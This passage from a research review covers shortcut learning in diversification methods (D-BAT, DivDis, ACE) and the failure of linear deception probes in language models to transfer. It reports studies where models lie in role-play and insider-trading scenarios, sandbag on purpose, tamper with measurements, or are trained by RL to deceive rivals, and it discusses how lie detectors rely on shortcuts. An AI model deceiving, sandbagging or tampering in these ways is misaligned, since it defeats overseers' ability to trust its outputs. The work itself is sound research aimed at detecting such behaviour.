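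D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target image, which fits the source labels only at r = 0, when every background is misleading. The bird and background classifiers are then exact opposites, so D-BAT's penalty is the right one. At r = 0.5, half of the penalty pushes the second network to misclassify birds with matching backgrounds. This also explains why the two groups disagree about mutual information, which treats exactly opposite classifiers as identical. Pagliardini and colleagues object to this property, while Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage.

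*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proved a similar result for linear classifiers in the plane and then varied r on MNIST-CIFAR. D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Retuning the penalty strength for each r did not remove the pattern.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. As r rose from 0 to 0.5, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while that of a DivDis variant that trains its heads in sequence rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. At r = 1, where the two features always agree in the unlabelled images, D-BAT scored 74.6% and the DivDis variant 73.2%.

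### Architecture, pretraining and more heads

Benoit and colleagues also compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, five of which are shown in the table. ViT is a vision transformer, and MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining without labels. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies under complete correlation. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object. Its source data here are clip art and product pictures, and its target data are ordinary photographs.

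| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3 |

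On Waterbirds, both methods more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50, but DivDis lowered that of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained at most about six points over ordinary training, while replacing the pretrained ResNet-50 with the ViT gained almost 18. All these results assume that someone picks the best head without error, so choosing it with a few labels could only lower them.

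The best network for D-BAT also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training set of CIFAR-10 photographs. With the first, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a plain fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18. Each architecture tends to learn a different shortcut first, and D-BAT works well when the unlabelled images always contradict that shortcut.

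Adding heads did not make up for a poor choice of network. On Waterbirds, DivDis with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. With a ViT, D-BAT's second network reached 57.2%, and the next three reached about 45% each. DivDis did even worse with many heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over all pairs of heads makes the penalty hard to optimise.

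They also prove that diversity alone cannot guarantee a good head. For n unlabelled images, there can be 2n − 1 sets of predictions, or seven for four images, such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is more than 50% accurate. A flexible network could produce any of these sets while fitting the source labels, so success depends on which patterns it tends to learn.

### The reply open to defenders

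Defenders can accept this proof and keep using the methods, because ordinary training relies on such preferences too. If a network can produce any set of predictions on new images, no training method guarantees that its predictions will be right. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds also works far better with a pretrained network, so the dependence on pretraining is not specific to disagreement.

The methods can also help when r is not at its best value. D-BAT's best case is r = 0, but Pagliardini and colleagues obtained their 94.8% and 73.3% on balanced unlabelled images. The collage results suggest that extra heads are useful when there are extra features to find, and Waterbirds has only two obvious ones. These replies are less convincing for DivDis with vision transformers, where it often did worse than ordinary training.

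The remaining practical problem is that r is unknown without target labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating r and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable r.

### Selective disagreement

A third option is to require disagreement on only some of the unlabelled examples. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ACE, in which the user sets a lower bound on 1 − r, the share of target examples where the features disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a bound of 10%, ACE finds the 50 images on which head 1 is most likely to predict 0 and head 2 to predict 1, and the 50 most likely to show the reverse. It trains the heads to make those predictions confidently and leaves the other 900 images out of the penalty. ACE repeats the selection on every batch and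 raises the bound gradually from zero during training.

If the bound holds, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head together reach the lowest possible loss. Unlike with DivDis or D-BAT, this is true for a range of r. Training on confident predictions also discourages a boundary that runs halfway between the two features. Sequential training can produce such a boundary when neither feature is much easier than the other, because the first network then mixes them.

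Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six completely correlated datasets, using test labels to match heads to features. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best when the features disagreed on 10% of the target examples, and its accuracy fell as disagreement became more common. With a bound of 50%, it did best when they disagreed on at least half of the examples, and poorly below that. The user therefore still has to choose a suitable bound, which Daniels and colleagues propose doing with the help of the loss on held-out source data and unlabelled target data.

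They also applied ACE to measurement tampering in language models, where sensors report whether an outcome occurred and an AI system might alter the readings without producing the outcome. The readings are always accurate in the trusted training data, so a detector can learn to predict either the readings or the outcome. ACE performed competitively on a measurement tampering benchmark without using the sensor readings from the untrusted data. It needs some tampering among the unlabelled examples, since otherwise the readings and the outcome always match.

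## Probes for truth and deception in language models

A language model can give a false answer even when its internal activations contain the correct one. Researchers train linear probes on these activations to try to catch lies that the text alone does not reveal. The training examples usually come from one artificial setting where the model gives both honest and deceptive answers. The deceptive answers may also contain more denials, concern different topics or follow a prompt that tells the model to lie, and a probe can use any of these differences as a shortcut.

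Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct also do worse outside their training distribution. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports results for such probes on a Llama model, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A probe on a middle layer scored 0.58 on its own training distribution, 0.29 on a dataset left out of training, and 0.25 when the training data came from a different task.

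### A deception probe trained on role-play

Yoo and Skapars studied this failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using activations from layer 15 averaged over each answer. Their source data were 231 answers, 59 honest and 172 deceptive, from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They tested the probes on three targets:

- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
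- In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden its use of inside information and must say whether it used any.
- In Sandbagging, the prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

A probe trained on the full source activations had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on these targets. To check whether the activations contained enough information, Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 principal components of the source activations and trained new probes on labelled target answers in that space. The new probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the information was present, but the source probe had learned a direction that did not transfer well.

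They then looked for a subset of the 100 components that would transfer better. A greedy search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target answers, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The target labels only selected the components, and the probe's weights still came from the source data. The search chose 15 components on average for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. On the two harder targets, this nearly closed the gap:

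| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Insider Trading Confirm left little room for improvement, and there even the highest-variance components did as well as the selected ones.

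The components that a source-trained probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so the useful subset could not be identified from source labels. Of the top 15 components by source weight, the greedy search selected one for Insider Trading Report, none for Insider Trading Confirm and one for Sandbagging, while random selection would have included about five in total.

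Ranking components by the weights of a target-trained probe was also unreliable. It worked well on Insider Trading Report, but on Sandbagging the resulting probe scored below 0.5, probably because the final probe still took its weights from the source. If a component predicts deception in the target but honesty in the source, including it makes the probe worse.

The selection from descriptions used no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the source examples that scored highest and lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in each of two runs. A probe on these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the greedy selection on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging.

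The descriptions give some idea of what transfers. One component that the greedy search chose for both of these targets contrasted denial or deflection with giving details, and GPT-5-mini rated it 6. Another component chosen for both contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status, but it was rated only 3 because it seemed specific to the topic. Descriptions can therefore help identify some useful components but miss others.

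### Directions ordered by source loss

Principal components are orthogonal, and their scores are uncorrelated on the source data. In a least-squares probe, a component's weight times its standard deviation is therefore proportional to its correlation with the source label. Yoo and Skapars ranked components by this product, so their ranking measures how well each component alone predicts the source label, but only approximately, because they used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

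Any method that orders directions by source loss, including Project and Probe, can discard useful directions if they predict the source label only weakly. Those directions come late in the order, so a small d cuts them off.

However, the experiment does not directly test Project and Probe. Yoo and Skapars selected from components ordered by variance, whereas Project and Probe learns new combinations of all the coordinates. Project and Probe also fits its final weights to target labels, so it could reverse a direction that has the wrong sign. Each greedy search used four fifths of the labelled target answers (about 100 for Insider Trading Confirm, 200 for Insider Trading Report and 500 for Sandbagging), many more than a few-label method would have. The results also come from one model and one source dataset with only 59 honest answers, so the source ranking is noisy.

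The directions can also come from data other than the labelled source examples. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. They then trained probes on ordinary deception datasets, using only the activations' projections onto the first three components.

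These probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of training and test datasets, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes transferred poorly. Their accuracy on the training distribution sometimes fell. A similar set of characters also worked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The method still depends on people to judge which characters are deceptive, but their judgement is not tied to the wording of one dataset.

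### When truth and the expected answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a test case in which the truth correlates completely with another property. The prompt gives a language model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe cannot rely on the letter alone.

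With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on ally trials could therefore be measuring either, just as a classifier trained on perfectly matched birds and backgrounds could be using either. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

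Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

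Reversing the first probe would have made it fail on allies. The true value is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe cannot compute it from those two features alone. Training on the mixed data produced a different direction, whose cosine with the ally-trained direction was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four of the trained models.

Complete correlation does not always lead a probe to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value on every trial, whatever the flag was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials.

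In another experiment, Jayabahu changed only the prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. On one prompt's rival trials, a probe trained on that prompt's ally trials scored 0.080, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986. Both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly. A few labelled rival trials would have been enough to choose between them.

Mixed training used twice as many examples as ally training, which may explain why it helped. It also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have before catching the model lying. The prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may simply read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. However, that model lied to rivals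 on only some trials, and reinforcement learning never produced a reliable deceiver on this version.

### Stress tests of existing probes

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes, plus a version of one adapted to chat. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if it was sincere for the character.

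In these data, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers under the character's prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Three further tests set truth against another property that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer.
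- **Compliance:** only the false answer follows the formatting instruction. For example, asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful:

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
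|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, using principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
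| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most existing probes scored well when the prompt revealed the answer, but the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. On the compliance test, every existing probe but one scored below 0.5, and the exception had its sign reversed on some of the other tests. Flipping the sign of a probe that scored 0.032 would raise its score on this test to 0.968, but the probe might then be using compliance in reverse, just as the background can be used in reverse on the mismatched Waterbirds target.

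The new probe is a logistic regression on a single layer. Its training data include true and false facts, negated facts, and questions where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. In this last group, the true answer is unlikely and violates the instruction, so the probe cannot use likelihood or compliance as a stand-in for truth. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence, and the probe scored at least 0.900 on them across all three language models.

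These tests probably do not cover every shortcut. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the same character's prompt.

### Several orthogonal probes for one concept

Researchers have repeatedly found many orthogonal directions that predict truth or deception. The blog post *what discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* describes an experiment with contrast-consistent search, which trains a truth probe without labels by looking for consistent answers to yes-no questions. The author trained 20 probes, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. For one language model, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. But removing the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements lowered it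 to about 50%.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied iterative nullspace projection to arguments for right and wrong answers. They found about 20 deception-related directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. They did not test whether these directions transferred to another dataset. As with gender in word embeddings, the number of directions does not show how many separate features there are. Twenty coordinates that all contain the same feature with slightly different noise give 20 orthogonal and accurate predictors, which will all fail together if the feature is a shortcut.

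Some methods nevertheless rely on orthogonality to make probes different. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Two Birds with One Stone*, 2025) trained several truth probes with a penalty that they say makes each one capture independent features. The penalty they give, the sum of sigmoid(θi·θj) over pairs of probes, keeps falling as the dot products become more negative, so it favours opposed probes over orthogonal ones. They used the probes to choose which parts of the model to edit and did not test whether the features were independent.

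Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (*From Directions to Cones*, 2025) tested whether sets of orthogonal directions could change a model's answers. They trained up to five directions together, then removed random positive combinations of them from the activations. With five directions, this flipped 97% to 100% of correct answers in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 27% in one with 2 billion. So several orthogonal directions can affect true-or-false answers, but the result does not show that probes along them would detect lies in new settings.

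*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of transfer. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement, including definitions, logic and ethics, and with other forms of lying, such as changing a correct answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on one kind of statement mostly worked on the other kinds, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on lies told to please the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them.

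Ying and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to all the datasets together to find several directions. The first five orthogonal directions were all accurate across the datasets. After removing the directions that several datasets shared, they trained further probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes worked well on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. Both groups of directions were orthogonal, so orthogonality did not determine whether they transferred. But the test of the general directions used only datasets that were also in their training data, so it does not show that those directions would work on a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues also did not try combining the directions using a few labels from a new dataset.

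They also compared the angles between probes with how well the probes transferred between datasets. The ordinary cosine between weight vectors was near zero for most pairs of datasets. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though its weights were almost orthogonal to those of the probe trained on empirical facts. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%.

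The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues leave open why it predicts transfer so well, but the earlier least-squares result may explain it. A probe's correlation with the best probe for the test data equals its correlation with the label divided by the best probe's correlation with the label. The divisor hardly varies, because all the probes were nearly perfect on their own data. With two equally common classes and normally distributed scores, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 with the label correspond to AUROCs of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.97, so the relationship is nearly linear. The weighted cosine therefore measures almost the same thing as AUROC. Computing it requires a probe trained on target labels, so it cannot show in advance which direction will transfer.
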